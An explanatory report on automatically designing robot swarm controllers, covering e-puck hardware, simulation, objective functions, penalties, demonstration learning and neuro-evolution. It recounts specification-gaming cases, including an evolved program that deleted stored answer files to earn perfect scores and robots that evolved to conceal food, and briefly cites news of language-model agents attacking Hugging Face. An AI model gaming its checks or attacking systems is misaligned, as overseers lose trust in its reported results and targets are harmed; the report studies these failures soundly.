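# Automatic design of robot swarm controllers, and how predictable and safe the results are

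## Robot swarms and the problem of programming them

A robot swarm is a group of robots that coordinate by acting on what their own sensors detect and what nearby robots communicate to them. The swarm has no leader or central controller and does not depend on outside infrastructure. According to *Automatic Design of Robot Swarms* (Francesca and Birattari, 2016), swarms are usually built for missions that a single robot could not accomplish alone. Research swarms range from a handful of robots to the 1,024 small Kilobots that a Harvard group ran in 2014. Most have worked on laboratory floors.

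A robot's controller is the program that turns its sensor readings into actions, and usually every robot in the swarm runs a copy of the same one. The swarm's collective behaviour is what it does as a whole, such as gathering in one place or spreading out over an area. Roboticists call that behaviour emergent when it arises from interactions and no single robot's program spells it out. Francesca and Birattari review a very simple example by Gauci and colleagues. Each robot had a sensor that detected only whether another robot was straight ahead, and its controller consisted of a left and a right wheel speed for each of the two possible readings. With the right four speeds, the robots gather into a cluster, even though nothing in those numbers refers to a cluster. Gauci and colleagues tested the result on forty robots.

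A person can write the controller, or an optimisation or generation process can produce it. The second approach is called automatic design if no human intervenes after specifying the mission, meaning the task and the environment in which the swarm must do it. Automatic design saves a great deal of skilled labour, but because nobody wrote the program, it is harder to know in advance what the swarm will do.

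This report is about swarms of physical robots. In 2026 news coverage, "AI swarm" usually means a group of software agents built on language models. For example, *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?*, from CBS News, describes an attack by OpenAI agents on the AI developer Hugging Face.

### The e-puck and ARGoS

Much of the research on automatic design uses the e-puck, a two-wheeled robot that engineers at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, developed for teaching. Mondada, Bonani and colleagues (2009) write in *The e-puck, a Robot Designed for Education in Engineering* that they wanted students to run it on the desk next to the computer. They estimated that a robot needs a space about ten times its own diameter, so they limited the diameter to 80 mm. GCtronic's *e-puck Robot Specifications* list a diameter of 70 mm (Mondada and colleagues give 75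 mm), a weight of 150 g and about three hours of battery life. The basic model has 8 kB of working memory.

For swarm experiments researchers add sensors that read the colour of the floor and a board that measures the distance and direction of neighbouring e-pucks. They then fix a reference model, which lists exactly what a controller may read and what it may set. The one that Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues (2015), in *AutoMoDe-Chocolate*, used for a swarm of 20 e-pucks looks like this:

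| Variable | Values |
|---|---|
| Read: eight proximity sensors | 0 (nothing within 3 cm) to 1 (obstacle closer than 1 cm) |
| Read: eight light sensors | 0 (no light source) to 1 (saturated) |
| Read: three ground sensors | black, grey or white |
| Read: number of neighbours | 0 to 20 |
| Read: distance and angle of each neighbour | up to 0.70 m, any direction |
| Set: speed of left and right wheel | −0.16 to 0.16 m/s |

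The controller reads and sets these variables every 100 ms, so a robot at full speed travels 1.6 cm between decisions. The speed limit varies between documents. *Reference models for AutoMoDe* (Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues, 2018) lists the same model with 0.12 m/s, and GCtronic puts the robot's maximum at 0.15 m/s.

Robots in this set-up perceive neighbours only locally, within 0.70 m, or ten body widths. The arena in the 2015 experiments measured 4.91 square metres, so a robot can perceive neighbours in at most about a third of it. The distance board can also carry messages, but this reference model leaves that function out.

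Researchers normally run controllers on simulated robots before loading them onto real ones. ARGoS, the simulator in these experiments, computes the physics of the robots and their surroundings in synchronised time steps. Pinciroli, Trianni and colleagues (2012) built it for large swarms. In *ARGoS*, they report that computing time grows in proportion to the number of robots, and that a two-dimensional simulation of 10,000 e-pucks took 60% of the time the real experiment would. Users choose how detailed each part of the model should be, so they can use computing time on detail only where the experiment needs it. Controllers access the robot's sensors and wheels through the same software interface in ARGoS and on the physical robot, and their code only needs recompiling to move from one to the other. The same code can still behave differently on the real robots because of differences between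 the simulated and real worlds, known as the reality gap.

### From the group's task to one robot's code

The requirements for a robot swarm describe what the group should do, such as gather on a black spot or cover the floor while avoiding certain patches. The code, however, runs on each robot and sets its wheel speeds based on its current sensor readings. Francesca and colleagues note that there is no general approach for deriving the code for individual robots from the requirements for the group.

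In *Automatic Off-Line Design of Robot Swarms*, a manifesto for the field, Birattari, Ligot and colleagues (2019) attribute this difficulty to interactions. A swarm's collective behaviour results from the robots' encounters with each other and with their environment, which are too uncertain for a designer to specify in advance. They conclude that, in the general case, it is impossible to tell what the individual robots should do to achieve a desired collective behaviour. This rules out the usual engineering approach of formally deriving the parts from a specification of the whole.

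A derivation does exist for some special cases. Hamann and Wörn modelled a single robot with a Langevin equation, which physicists use for a particle under random forces, and derived from it a Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how a population of such particles spreads. Brambilla and colleagues had the designer state the properties the swarm should have, then refine a model of it using model checking, an exhaustive computation over the model's states. They tried this on aggregation and foraging with up to 20 e-puck robots. Francesca and colleagues reviewed these methods and found that most rely on strong assumptions or fit only specific tasks, and that Brambilla's requires extensive knowledge of the domain.

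So designers mostly work by trial and error. They write a rule for the individual robot, run a simulation, watch what the group does, then change the rule and try again. Francesca and colleagues documented this process in detail in their 2015 study, which compared their software with human designers. Five doctoral students, each with about two years of experience in swarm robotics, received a description of a mission, the formula for its score and an empty program that left the robots standing still. They had four hours per mission. They could consult the internet, reuse their own old code and run as many simulations as they liked, but they could not test on the physical robots.

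The result depends on the designer's intuition and skill, and each new mission requires another round of work. But the designer watches the swarm throughout, which Francesca and colleagues think is arguably more informative for a human than the score.

### Design as optimisation

Automatic design gives up on reasoning from the group to the individual. It tries out a large number of individual programs and measures what the group does with each. Francesca and colleagues describe the aim as maximising the expected value of a performance measure over the initial conditions and the contingencies of a run. In symbols:

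c⋆ = arg max E[ F(c, s, ω) ], over all c in C

C is the set of controllers that the method can produce, for example every setting of the weights in a neural network of a given shape, and c is one controller from that set. The starting conditions of a run, such as the robots' initial positions, are written s, and ω is the randomness during the run, mainly noise in sensors and motors. F is the objective function, the formula that scores the run, for instance by counting the robots inside a shelter at every time step. E is the average of that score over all values of s and ω, weighted by their probability. "Arg max" means the controller with the highest average, which is called c⋆. If lower scores are better, the formula uses a minimum instead.

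Nobody can compute this average exactly, since there are endlessly many ways to start a run and to disturb it. The design process estimates it from n simulated runs:

Ê(c) = (1/n) · [ F(c, s₁, ω₁) + … + F(c, sₙ, ωₙ) ]

The most common n in evolutionary swarm robotics is 10, though Francesca and Birattari found values from 3 to 100. A typical search discards candidates with poor averages, generates new ones near those that remain, and repeats this until its budget of simulations runs out. In the 2015 study the budget was 200,000 runs per mission, which a cluster with 400 processor cores completed in about two hours and twenty minutes. Each run simulated a two-minute mission, so the search covered about 278 days of swarm operation. A human who watched simulations at normal speed for the whole four hours would see 120 runs.

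Sometimes C is small enough to test every controller in it. The controller of Gauci and colleagues has four numbers, each with 21 possible values, and they simulated all 194,481 combinations. When C is larger, the search returns the best controller it found, and we usually can't tell how far that controller is from c⋆.

People still write F, choose C, and build the simulator that s and ω come from. Choosing C rules out every behaviour that no controller in C can produce.

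### Off-line and on-line, automatic and semi-automatic

Off-line design is finished before the robots start work. In the version that Birattari and colleagues define, an optimisation algorithm searches a space of possible designs, using simulation to score them, and the selected design is then installed on the robots in their target environment. They also require that the method serve a whole class of missions without adjustment to any one of them, and that no human intervene in the design after the mission has been specified. They define a class as a set of missions together with the probability that each will come up, which makes it possible to define a method's expected performance across missions.

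Birattari and colleagues give the example of an imaginary gardener, Fiorella, who takes a robot swarm to three or four customers a day around Brussels. Customers fill in a form with the size and shape of the garden and the jobs they want done. While she drives, her computers use simulations of that garden to design a controller, which she uploads to the robots when she arrives. She has no time to test the controller first, and she could not supervise its design while driving. Birattari and colleagues acknowledge that if Fiorella had only one garden to look after, she would do better to design by hand or semi-automatically, because setting up an automatic method is worthwhile only over a series of missions.

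In semi-automatic design, a person runs the optimisation, looks at the resulting behaviour, adds a term to the objective function or changes the algorithm, and repeats this until the result is satisfactory. Much published work that looks automatic is actually semi-automatic, and Birattari and colleagues complain that articles tend to present only the final setting, leaving out how many rounds it took and which ideas failed. *Disentangling automatic and semi-automatic approaches*, a 2020 article by Birattari, Ligot and Hasselmann, is devoted to the distinction. Their laboratory, IRIDIA at the Université libre de Bruxelles, presents the article as a framing of the field's central ideas. The distinction also matters for safety, because a designer who inspects the behaviour and reruns the optimisation will catch at least the grosser surprises, whereas in the example of Fiorella's van nobody sees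 the behaviour until the robots are in the customer's garden.

On-line design continues on the robots while they operate. Its advantage is that the robots experience the actual environment and can adapt when it changes. In an early experiment by Watson and colleagues, eight robots drew power from an electrified floor so that their batteries would not run down. They learned to move towards a light by broadcasting mutated copies of their best controllers to each other. Francesca and Birattari describe several drawbacks of the approach. The robots have little time and computing power for the search. They can use only scores that each robot can work out from local information, which limits the missions. Because every candidate runs on a real robot, designers also have to recognise potentially dangerous controllers and remove them from the search space beforehand. At any given moment the robots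 may all be running different controllers, and they may later replace the ones that were tested before deployment.

### Three senses of predictability

A swarm can be predictable in its score, in the kind of behaviour it will show, or in the limits of that behaviour, without being predictable in the other two.

Predicting the score means knowing before deployment roughly what value F will take in the real environment. The search gives the winning controller's average score in simulation, but there are two reasons to distrust it as a prediction. The search chose the winner from thousands of candidates after testing each on only a few noisy runs, so part of its lead is probably luck. The average was also measured in simulation, not on the real floor or in the garden. Birattari and colleagues list as an open question whether the drop in performance on deployment can be predicted, and Antoine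 Ligot writes in his doctoral thesis that the field lacks a procedure that reliably predicts real-world performance.

Different kinds of behaviour can earn the same score. Suppose the objective function F adds up the number of robots in a shelter at each time step. A swarm in which ten robots enter and stay can get the same total as one in which all twenty keep moving in and out. Automatic design does not distinguish between the two. Francesca and colleagues state that their automatic methods retain only the value of the objective function from each simulation, and that they leave out the graphics to make the simulation faster. Hand-written controllers are not fully transparent either, because their collective behaviour also emerges from interactions, and in the 2015 study the human designers' controllers suffered from the reality gap too. But a human designer had a behaviour in mind and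 watched the swarm until that behaviour more or less appeared.

The limits of behaviour are the things the swarm will not do, whatever the starting positions and the noise. These limits are often what matters most for safety, but maximising an average score does little to enforce them. A controller that scores 100 in 99 runs out of 100 and 0 in the other has a mean of 99, so it ranks above one that scores 98 every time. The search may also miss rare failures, because one that happens once in a thousand runs has about a 1% chance of appearing in ten evaluations. If F does not measure a type of failure, such as robots bumping into a bystander, that failure does not lower the controller's score however often it happens.

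The limits are even harder to state outside the laboratory. Garzón Ramos and Hauert (2024), in *Designing robot swarms*, observe that most automatic methods still treat the swarm as a closed system, in which the uncertainty comes mainly from the swarm itself. But a swarm in the real world will meet people, animals and other machines. The design process will have tested how Fiorella's robots respond to a customer's dog running among them only if somebody included a dog in the simulator.

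## Stating the mission as a score

The search compares controllers only by the objective function F, so whatever people want from the swarm has to appear in that function. A mission usually starts as a sentence or two of plain language. Somebody then turns it into a formula using quantities that a simulator can compute and a camera above the real arena can measure, mostly the robots' positions over time.

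Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*, did this for several missions with 20 e-pucks. In one of them the robots must choose one of two black areas and gather there. The score is

F = Σₜ Σᵢ Iᵢ(t)

where Iᵢ(t) is 1 if robot i is in the area with the majority of robots at time t, and 0 otherwise. A run lasts 180 seconds. Because the sum covers the whole run, speed counts: if all 20 robots arrive after 60 seconds and stay, the swarm gets two-thirds of the maximum. A swarm that splits eleven to nine gets at most 55%, even if every robot is standing on black.

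In another mission, the robots must pass from north to south through a gate in the middle of the arena. The score is K − K′, the number of correct crossings minus the number of wrong-way crossings. If the score were K alone, a robot could raise it by driving back and forth through the gate. The subtraction cancels that gain, so the robot has to return north by another route to raise the score again. Ten correct crossings with none wrong give the same score as sixty correct and fifty wrong. If wrong-way traffic does harm in itself, for example because robots meet head-on in the gate, K′ needs a larger weight.

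### Coverage with forbidden areas

One of the doctoral students in the 2015 study by Francesca and colleagues defined a mission called coverage with forbidden areas. Three black circles, each 0.6 m across, take up about 17% of the arena floor. Twenty robots have 120 seconds to cover the arena while avoiding the circles. The score, which the design process tries to make as low as possible, is

F = E[ d(T) ]

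Here T is the end of the run, and d(T) is the distance from a point in the arena to the closest robot that is not in a forbidden area. E averages that distance over all points of the arena. The design process then averages the result over its simulated runs.

The average distance cannot be less than 18.6 cm, which is what it would be if each robot stood at the centre of its own disc containing a twentieth of the floor. For twenty robots scattered at random, it would be roughly 25 cm, ignoring the walls and the circles. Reasonable controllers therefore differ by only a few centimetres, and Francesca and colleagues found differences of about that size between their automatic methods and their human designers.

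The mission requires robots to avoid the forbidden areas, but the scoring formula enforces this only weakly. The controller acts every 100 ms, so a run has 1,200 control steps, and only the robots' positions at the last step are scored. A robot that drives across a black circle at step 600 gets the same score as if it had gone round, provided it ends up in the same place. Crossing the circle at the full speed of 0.16 m/s takes just under four seconds, while following the edge halfway round takes about six. A controller that uses the time saved to reach better final positions ranks higher.

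Even at the last step, the score includes no separate penalty for a robot standing in a forbidden black area. The formula just excludes that robot when calculating the distance to the closest one. If the other nineteen are ideally placed, excluding it raises the average distance by half a centimetre, from 18.6 to 19.1 cm.

I inferred these shortcuts from the formula, and Francesca and colleagues do not report that their swarms took them. Their rules allowed a stricter formula, because the score had to be computable from the robots' positions and orientations every 100 ms, which is enough to count every step a robot spends on black.

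### Putting a price on violations

The obvious repair is to add that count to the score:

G = E[ d(T) ] + λ · V

V is the number of robot-steps spent on black, where a robot-step is one robot for one control step. Twenty robots over 1,200 control steps make 24,000 robot-steps. If every robot drives straight across one circle once, V is about 750, or 3% of the total. λ is the penalty for each robot-step on black, in centimetres of average distance.

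The table compares four imaginary controllers at three penalty values. The distances are made up, but within the range the geometry allows. Lower scores are better.

| Controller | Average distance | V | G at λ = 0.001 cm | G at λ = 0.01 cm | G at λ = 0.1 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All robots go round | 24.0 cm | 0 | 24.00 | 24.00 | 24.00 |
| One robot clips an edge | 23.5 cm | 4 | 23.50 | 23.54 | 23.90 |
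| A few robots cut corners | 23.0 cm | 40 | 23.04 | 23.40 | 27.00 |
| Every robot crosses a circle | 22.0 cm | 750 | 22.75 | 29.50 | 97.00 |

At the lowest penalty weight λ, the controller that sends every robot across a circle scores best. When λ is ten times higher, the best controller cuts corners, and when it is a hundred times higher, the best controller still clips an edge. The controller that obeys the rule does not score best at any of these weights. In general, a violation improves the score whenever the gain in coverage is larger than λ · V, so raising λ makes violations fewer and smaller but does not rule them out.

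A very high penalty comes close to a prohibition. *Show me what you want* (Gharbi, Kuckling and colleagues, 2023), which used the same mission, puts the theoretical maximum of the average distance at 250 cm. With λ at 250 cm, any run with a violation scores worse than any run without one. But the search compares averages over runs, so a controller that spends one robot-step on black in every thousand runs incurs an average penalty of only 0.25 cm. If the same behaviour improves coverage by half a centimetre, the controller still scores better overall. High penalties also distort the early search, when most candidates are poor and the penalty on V far outweighs the coverage term, while a robot that starts on grey floor and never moves incurs no penalty.

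A hard constraint works differently:

minimise E[ d(T) ], subject to V = 0 in every run

If staying off the black circles is a hard constraint, the search discards any candidate that violates it, however good its coverage. It is difficult to state such a constraint so that the robots can meet it. If they start at random places across the whole floor, three or four will usually begin on black, so the rule needs an exception for leaving. The e-puck's ground sensors are under its front, so it detects a circle only when its front edge is already over it. By then it has broken the rule if any part of its body counts as inside. If the rule instead counts a robot as inside when its centre crosses the line, the robot has about two control steps at full speed in which to turn.

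The search can also miss rare violations. If ten runs show no violations, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the violation rate is below about 26%. Separate software that enforces a limit while the robots operate does not depend on this sampling.

### Meeting the score and missing the intent

Researchers who use evolutionary algorithms have many stories about high scores for the wrong behaviour. Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked for them on the field's mailing lists and published 32 anecdotes, chosen from 90 submissions, in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). In one group of these, the scoring formula did not capture what the experimenter wanted.

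In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures to walk and scored them by their average ground speed over ten seconds. He got tall, rigid bodies that fell over, because falling gave them a high speed. Krcah later evolved creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some of the winners were tall towers that did not move. He then changed the score to the height reached by whichever block had started lowest. Some creatures scored nearly ten times better, and when he watched them he saw that they had a heavy head on a long pole and toppled over, swinging their foot into the air.

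Software repair has produced similar cases. The program GenProg evolves patches for faulty code and scores them by the number of tests they pass. When researchers gave it a broken sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order, it produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score measured how far a program's output differed from the correct answers, which were stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, after which it and all the others received perfect scores.

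In all these cases the experimenters found the problem by looking at the behaviour and then changed the formula, as in semi-automatic design. A fully automatic process would have put Krcah's toppling poles straight into use. Lehman and colleagues think this kind of mismatch is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises its users. Their collection can't show how often it happens, though, because people chose which stories to send in and there is no count of the experiments that went as planned. Few of the stories involve groups of robots.

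*The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009) reports an experiment on groups of robots, with the controls that anecdotes lack. The experiment simulated a population of 1,000 robots in 100 groups of ten. Each group moved around a 3 m by 3 m arena with a food source and a poison source. Both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range, from the colour of the paper underneath. Each robot gained a point for every unit of time near the food and lost one for every unit near the poison. It could also switch on a blue light, which the others could see with their cameras.

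A small neural network with 33 weights controlled each robot. After every generation, the researchers kept the 200 robots with the highest individual scores, recombined and mutated their weights, and randomly assigned the offspring to new groups. They ran this for 500 generations and repeated the whole process 20 times.

In a control version, every robot's blue light flashed at random, half the time. As the robots got better at finding food and staying there, more blue light came from around the food, and the robots evolved to drive towards blue. The light now showed where the food was, although signalling was not part of the score. But only eight of the ten robots fitted around the food, so a robot that attracted others could lose its place.

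In the main version, the robots' use of the light could also evolve. The information it gave about the food's direction, on a scale from 0 to 1, reached about 0.12 in generation 16 and then fell. From generation 53 on, robots were much less likely to light up near the food than near the poison. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never used the light near food, while 11.2% used it there more than half the time. The signal never disappeared completely. Mitri and colleagues explain that robots responded less to the light as it became less informative, so a robot that still lit up lost little by doing so.

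This was an experiment in evolutionary biology, and the researchers expected selection to favour concealment. But anyone who wanted a swarm that finds food quickly, and scored each robot on its own intake, would also have got robots that conceal where the food is. Most off-line design avoids this problem by giving every robot the same controller and scoring the group. The problem can return in on-line design, where robots may run different controllers and compute their own scores. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots*, a review of such systems, argues more generally that a swarm does better on the user's objective the more closely each robot's interest matches the group's welfare.

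### Several objectives at once

If a mission has more than one aim, a designer can keep the aims separate or combine them in one number. Another mission in the 2015 study, surface and perimeter coverage, combines them. The robots must spread over a white square and around the edge of a black circle. The score is the average distance to the nearest robot on the square, divided by 0.08 m, plus the corresponding distance for the edge, divided by 0.06 m. The divisors are the distances that nine ideally placed robots would achieve on each part, so a perfect swarm scores 2. A swarm that is perfect on the square and at twice the ideal distance on the edge scores 3, and so does one with the opposite result, so choosing these divisors means judging the two swarms equally good.

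Keeping the aims separate postpones that decision. In the table of forbidden-area controllers, none of the four is better than another on both distance and violations. Such a set is called a Pareto front, and a search can return the whole front and let a person choose, which suits semi-automatic design. In Fiorella's van nobody is free to choose, so the specification must still state how many centimetres a violation is worth.

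Research on automatic design has traditionally dealt with missions that have one design criterion. *Automatic design of robot swarms under concurrent design criteria* (Garzón Ramos, Pagnozzi and colleagues, 2024) investigates whether existing methods can be adapted to missions with several. It focuses on missions with two criteria and includes experiments on e-puck robots.

### Learning the objective from demonstrations

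Gharbi and colleagues tried to avoid writing the objective function by hand. Their method, Demo-Cho, infers it from five examples of where the robots should be at the end of a run. This is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm works out what a demonstrator is trying to achieve.

Demo-Cho first describes the robots' final positions with numbers called features. It measures each robot's distance x to every black or white region and to the nearest other robot, then converts each distance to 10^(−2x/d), where d is the arena's diameter. A feature is therefore 1 at zero distance and 0.1 at half the diameter. The forbidden-areas mission has 80 features, 20 for each of the three circles and 20 for the neighbours. The objective function is a weighted sum of the features. A support vector machine, a standard classification algorithm, sets the weights to distinguish the demonstrations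 from the results of all controllers designed so far. The design method Chocolate, which assembles prewritten modules, then produces a new controller for this objective, and the cycle repeats 50 times.

Gharbi and colleagues tested the method on four missions, with runs of 180 seconds. In simulation, its controllers scored about as well as those of two methods that had the original formulas. On real e-pucks, it matched Chocolate on all four missions, although every method did worse than in simulation. The method needed far more computing, with 500,000 simulated runs per design against 10,000 for the others.

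For the forbidden-areas mission, the largest weights it learned favoured having a robot close to each black circle, although one would expect a penalty for being close. A slight penalty on the fifth to eighth closest robots discouraged crowding. The swarms still covered the arena satisfactorily apart from two outliers, perhaps because the circles are far enough apart that keeping some robots near each one spreads the group out. But a person who read this objective to find out what the swarm must avoid would be misled.

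Like the original formula, demonstrations of final positions leave out how the robots got there. A user who puts twenty robots on grey floor may mean that they should never touch the black floor, or only that they should not finish on it, and the five examples would look the same in both cases. Gharbi and colleagues limit the method to missions that final positions can describe. They also note that they could measure its success only because each mission already had a formula.

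Kraus and Kuckling (2026), in *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms*, use demonstrations of the whole run. They write that a formula that scores only the outcome may give too little guidance early in the search, while one that also prescribes how to get there invites reward hacking, meaning high scores for unwanted behaviour. Formulas are also easy to get wrong. For a mission in which robots should drive at 0.1 m/s, the article gives the reward as the absolute difference between the target and actual speeds, without a minus sign. A search that maximised this would run the robots at their top speed of 0.31 m/s. The missing sign is probably an error in the text and not in the experiment.

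They point out that most earlier work took its demonstrations from an existing controller, which is of little use to someone who doesn't have one yet. In their tool, a person directs simulated robots with commands such as "stop", "come" and "leave". One neural network then learns to tell these demonstrations from the behaviour of robots controlled by a second network, which learns to make the two indistinguishable. The comparison uses the robots' actions and 23 numbers that describe the swarm, including its average speed, how tightly it is grouped and how recently a robot visited each part of the floor.

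With three TurtleBot 4 robots and six simple missions, the learned controllers performed about as well as the demonstrations, and did comparably on the real robots. However, none of the 23 numbers measures collisions, so a demonstrator who steers the robots clear of each other cannot directly convey that this matters. On the real robots, Kraus and Kuckling relied on a separate protection layer that overrode the controller when it detected a possible collision.

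### Missions in ordinary language

Some recent systems let the user state the mission in words. In *CommandSwarm* (2026), a language model turns a spoken or written command into a behaviour tree, and a parser and a list of permitted actions determine whether the robots may run it. *Compositional Coordination for Multi-Robot Teams with Large Language Models* (2025) covers missions with explicit finish conditions, such as covering at least 60% of a region, and allows rules such as switching to another task when a robot comes within a metre of a forbidden region. Such a rule applies throughout the run and takes effect before the robot reaches the boundary, so it is closer to what most people mean by "forbidden" than a score taken at the last step.

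A mission described in words can leave out requirements as easily as a formula can. *EgoSwarm* (2026), which learns robot behaviour from demonstrations by groups of people, gives all the robots a shared prompt with the objective and the conditions for completing it. In the box-moving example, two robots load the box onto a cart and a third takes it to the designated area, but the shared prompt does not mention anything the robots should avoid on the way.

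## Evolving or training a neural network controller

A neural network controller multiplies a robot's sensor readings by adjustable numbers, called weights, and adds up the results to get the wheel speeds. Designing the controller means finding good weights. *Recent trends in robot learning and evolution for swarm robotics* (Kuckling, 2023) describes evolution as the approach to automatic design that swarm roboticists have studied most. They have traditionally relied on neuro-evolution, which improves the weights by repeated selection and mutation.

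### EvoStick

Francesca and colleagues used a neuro-evolutionary method called EvoStick as a benchmark for other methods, so they fixed every detail of it. Its network has 24 inputs. Nineteen are readings from the e-puck's proximity, light and ground sensors, and the other five summarise the neighbouring robots. In the version that Hasselmann and colleagues tested, one of these five is the number of neighbours. For the other four, each neighbour at distance r is represented by a vector of length 1/(1 + r) pointing towards it. These vectors are added together, and the four inputs are the projections of the sum onto the robot's four diagonal directions.

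With a constant input called the bias, x₀, the left wheel's speed depends on the sum

w₀x₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w₂₄x₂₄

The right wheel has its own 25 weights, so there are 50 in all, each between −5 and 5. Suppose the weight connecting a left proximity sensor to the right wheel is strongly negative. An obstacle on the left then slows the right wheel, so the robot turns right, away from the obstacle.

The algorithm sets all 50 weights as follows:

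1. Create 100 networks with random weights.
2. Test each network in ten simulated runs, with a copy on every robot, and average the scores.
3. Copy the 20 best networks unchanged into the next generation.
4. Fill the other 80 places with mutated copies of those 20. A mutation adds a random number to every weight, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out, then test the final population again and choose the network with the highest average.

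Each generation takes 100 × 10 = 1,000 runs, so a budget of 200,000 runs allows about 200 generations, in which EvoStick tries roughly 16,000 different networks. Even if each weight could take only two values, there would be about 10¹⁵ combinations, so the search depends on good networks having better ones nearby. The mutations are fairly large. A mutated network is about a quarter as far from its parent as two random networks typically are from each other, and the mutation size stays the same throughout the search.

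An EvoStick network has no memory, so the same readings always produce the same speeds. This is a handicap in the foraging mission of Hasselmann and colleagues, where robots must visit a black food source and then return to a white nest with a light behind it. A human programmer would have the robot remember whether it had found food. An EvoStick robot can't do this, but it can still make round trips if its path happens to loop past both places. In simulation, Hasselmann and colleagues saw evolved swarms moving in orderly circles.

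### CMA-ES, xNES and NEAT

Hasselmann and colleagues compared EvoStick with three methods that are more advanced. One of them, CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), draws candidates from a probability distribution over the weights. It then moves the centre of the distribution towards the candidates that scored best, and reshapes the distribution to favour directions that led to improvement. If good networks tend to have both a high w₃ and a low w₁₇, later candidates will vary those two weights together. The step size also adapts, so the search can start with large steps and finish with small ones. Hasselmann and colleagues drew 100 candidates at a time and started with a spread of 5, half the range of a weight.

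xNES, or exponential natural evolution strategies, works in much the same way, but derives all its update rules from a single principle. Some researchers prefer it for that reason.

NEAT (neuro-evolution of augmenting topologies) evolves the network's structure as well as its weights, using mutations that can add nodes and connections. A new node usually makes a network worse until the weights around it have adapted, so NEAT groups similar networks into species, which protects new structures from early elimination (Wilhelm and Hughes, 2026, *SwarmCoDe*). Hasselmann and colleagues started some NEAT searches with every input connected to both outputs and others with no connections. Some versions could produce recurrent networks, which feed earlier activity back into the calculation and so give the robot a form of memory.

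They also tried CMA-ES and xNES on networks with a hidden layer, a row of nodes between the inputs and outputs. Without a hidden layer, each reading pushes a wheel's speed in a fixed direction, so if light on the left speeds up the right wheel on grey floor, it can't slow that wheel on black floor. A hidden layer lets the effect of one reading depend on another. The layer had 14 nodes including a bias, which raised the number of weights from 50 to 25 × 13 + 14 × 2 = 353.

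Neither the better search nor the richer networks meaningfully improved on EvoStick's results in the five missions, and all the evolved controllers did much worse on real e-pucks than in simulation.

NEAT has also had some success against hand-written controllers in simulation. In *Learning NEAT Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms*, Rajbhandari and Sofge (2023) had 20 simulated blimps cross a wall higher than their set altitude. Each blimp measures its height with a downward range sensor and treats another blimp below it as the floor, so a stack of three can lift the top one over. After 50 generations, an average of 16.7 blimps got across, compared with 12.1 or 15.3 for the hand-written controllers, depending on how the robots sensed their neighbours. However, the hand-written controller did better at surrounding a target.

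The wall mission also illustrates what Kuckling calls the bootstrapping problem. If the score counted only blimps that crossed, nearly all the first random networks would score zero, and selection would have little basis for choosing among them. Rajbhandari and Sofge therefore subtracted the distance between the wall and the closest blimp from the score whenever none got across. Another problem, deception, arises when the score rewards an easy but mediocre behaviour and the search settles on it. Designers can usually fix both problems by building knowledge of the mission into the score, but this gives up some of the independence from expert knowledge that made neuro-evolution attractive.

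### Learning from rewards

EvoStick reduces a whole simulated run to one number, whereas reinforcement learning uses the individual steps. At each step, a robot observes its surroundings, acts and receives a reward, and the algorithm adjusts the network to make actions followed by high reward more likely. A two-minute run with 20 e-pucks supplies 24,000 such steps. However, Rajbhandari and Sofge point out that someone must specify how much each action by each robot is worth to the swarm.

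In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several robots learn in a shared environment. Treating the swarm as a single learner quickly becomes impractical, because 20 robots with four possible actions each have about a trillion joint actions. The usual alternative is a shared policy, in which one network controls every robot using that robot's own observations. Kraus and Kuckling trained a shared policy, with a single network controlling their three robots in turn. All robots contribute experience to the same set of weights, and designers can later install a copy on each. But each robot's environment includes the other robots, so it keeps changing as they learn.

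Training in simulation can reduce this problem, because the simulator tracks every robot's position. In centralised training with decentralised execution, the algorithm uses that global information to evaluate the robots' actions, often through a second network called a critic. The policy receives only local observations, so the robots don't need the critic after training.

Kannapiran, Oikonomou and colleagues (2025), in *Ant-inspired Walling Strategies for Scalable Swarm Separation*, used this approach to keep two swarms of 30 robots apart while both spread over the same area. Each robot perceives the distance, direction and swarm membership of its seven nearest neighbours. Its network chooses between moving away from its own swarm, avoiding the other swarm, standing still and walking at random, rather than setting wheel speeds. Training lasted 500,000 steps, with a reward based on the area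 each swarm covered and how much the two areas overlapped. The robots don't have access to these global measures after training.

The baseline was a hand-designed controller modelled on army ants, which halt and form walls between foraging trails. When the swarms started at opposite edges, the trained controller settled in fewer than 250 steps and the hand-designed one in 400 to 500. When the robots started at random positions throughout the arena, the trained controller reduced overlap by 40–50% relative to the hand-designed one within 300 steps. The abstract presents that figure as a general result, but the results section gives it only for this starting arrangement.

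All of this took place in a custom simulator, and the comparison favours the trained controller because its reward drew on the same measures used to judge the result. Those measures are also crude. A swarm's area is measured as that of the smallest convex shape containing all its robots, so four robots in the corners of the arena would count as full coverage wherever the other 26 were.

More recent work combines learning with evolution. In *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design*, Díez and Aznar (2026) started with a navigation policy trained for a single robot, then used evolution to adapt it to a swarm exploring indoor spaces. The robots had only a camera and didn't communicate. The researchers tried CMA-ES and the cross-entropy method, a related algorithm that repeatedly samples candidates and refits its distribution to the best of them.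 The cross-entropy controller visited 36.2% more regions. Its coverage was statistically comparable to that of methods with more expensive distance sensors, and it used 31.4% less energy on average. These results, too, come entirely from a simulator.

### Crediting one robot for a group result

Rewarding the whole swarm gives each robot little information about its own contribution, but rewarding individual success can encourage robots to get in each other's way. According to Kuckling, no generally applicable method exists for dividing up a group reward, and most researchers do it by hand.

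One principled approach is the difference reward:

Dᵢ = G(whole swarm) − G(swarm without robot i)

A robot's difference reward is the group's score, G, minus the score the group would have had without that robot. Suppose 20 robots bring home 12 items, including one carried by robot 7. Robot 7 often blocks the nest entrance, and without it the others would have brought home 14. Robot 7 gets +1 if the reward counts only its own items and +12 if every robot gets the group's score. Its difference reward is 12 − 14 = −2, and only this reward discourages blocking.

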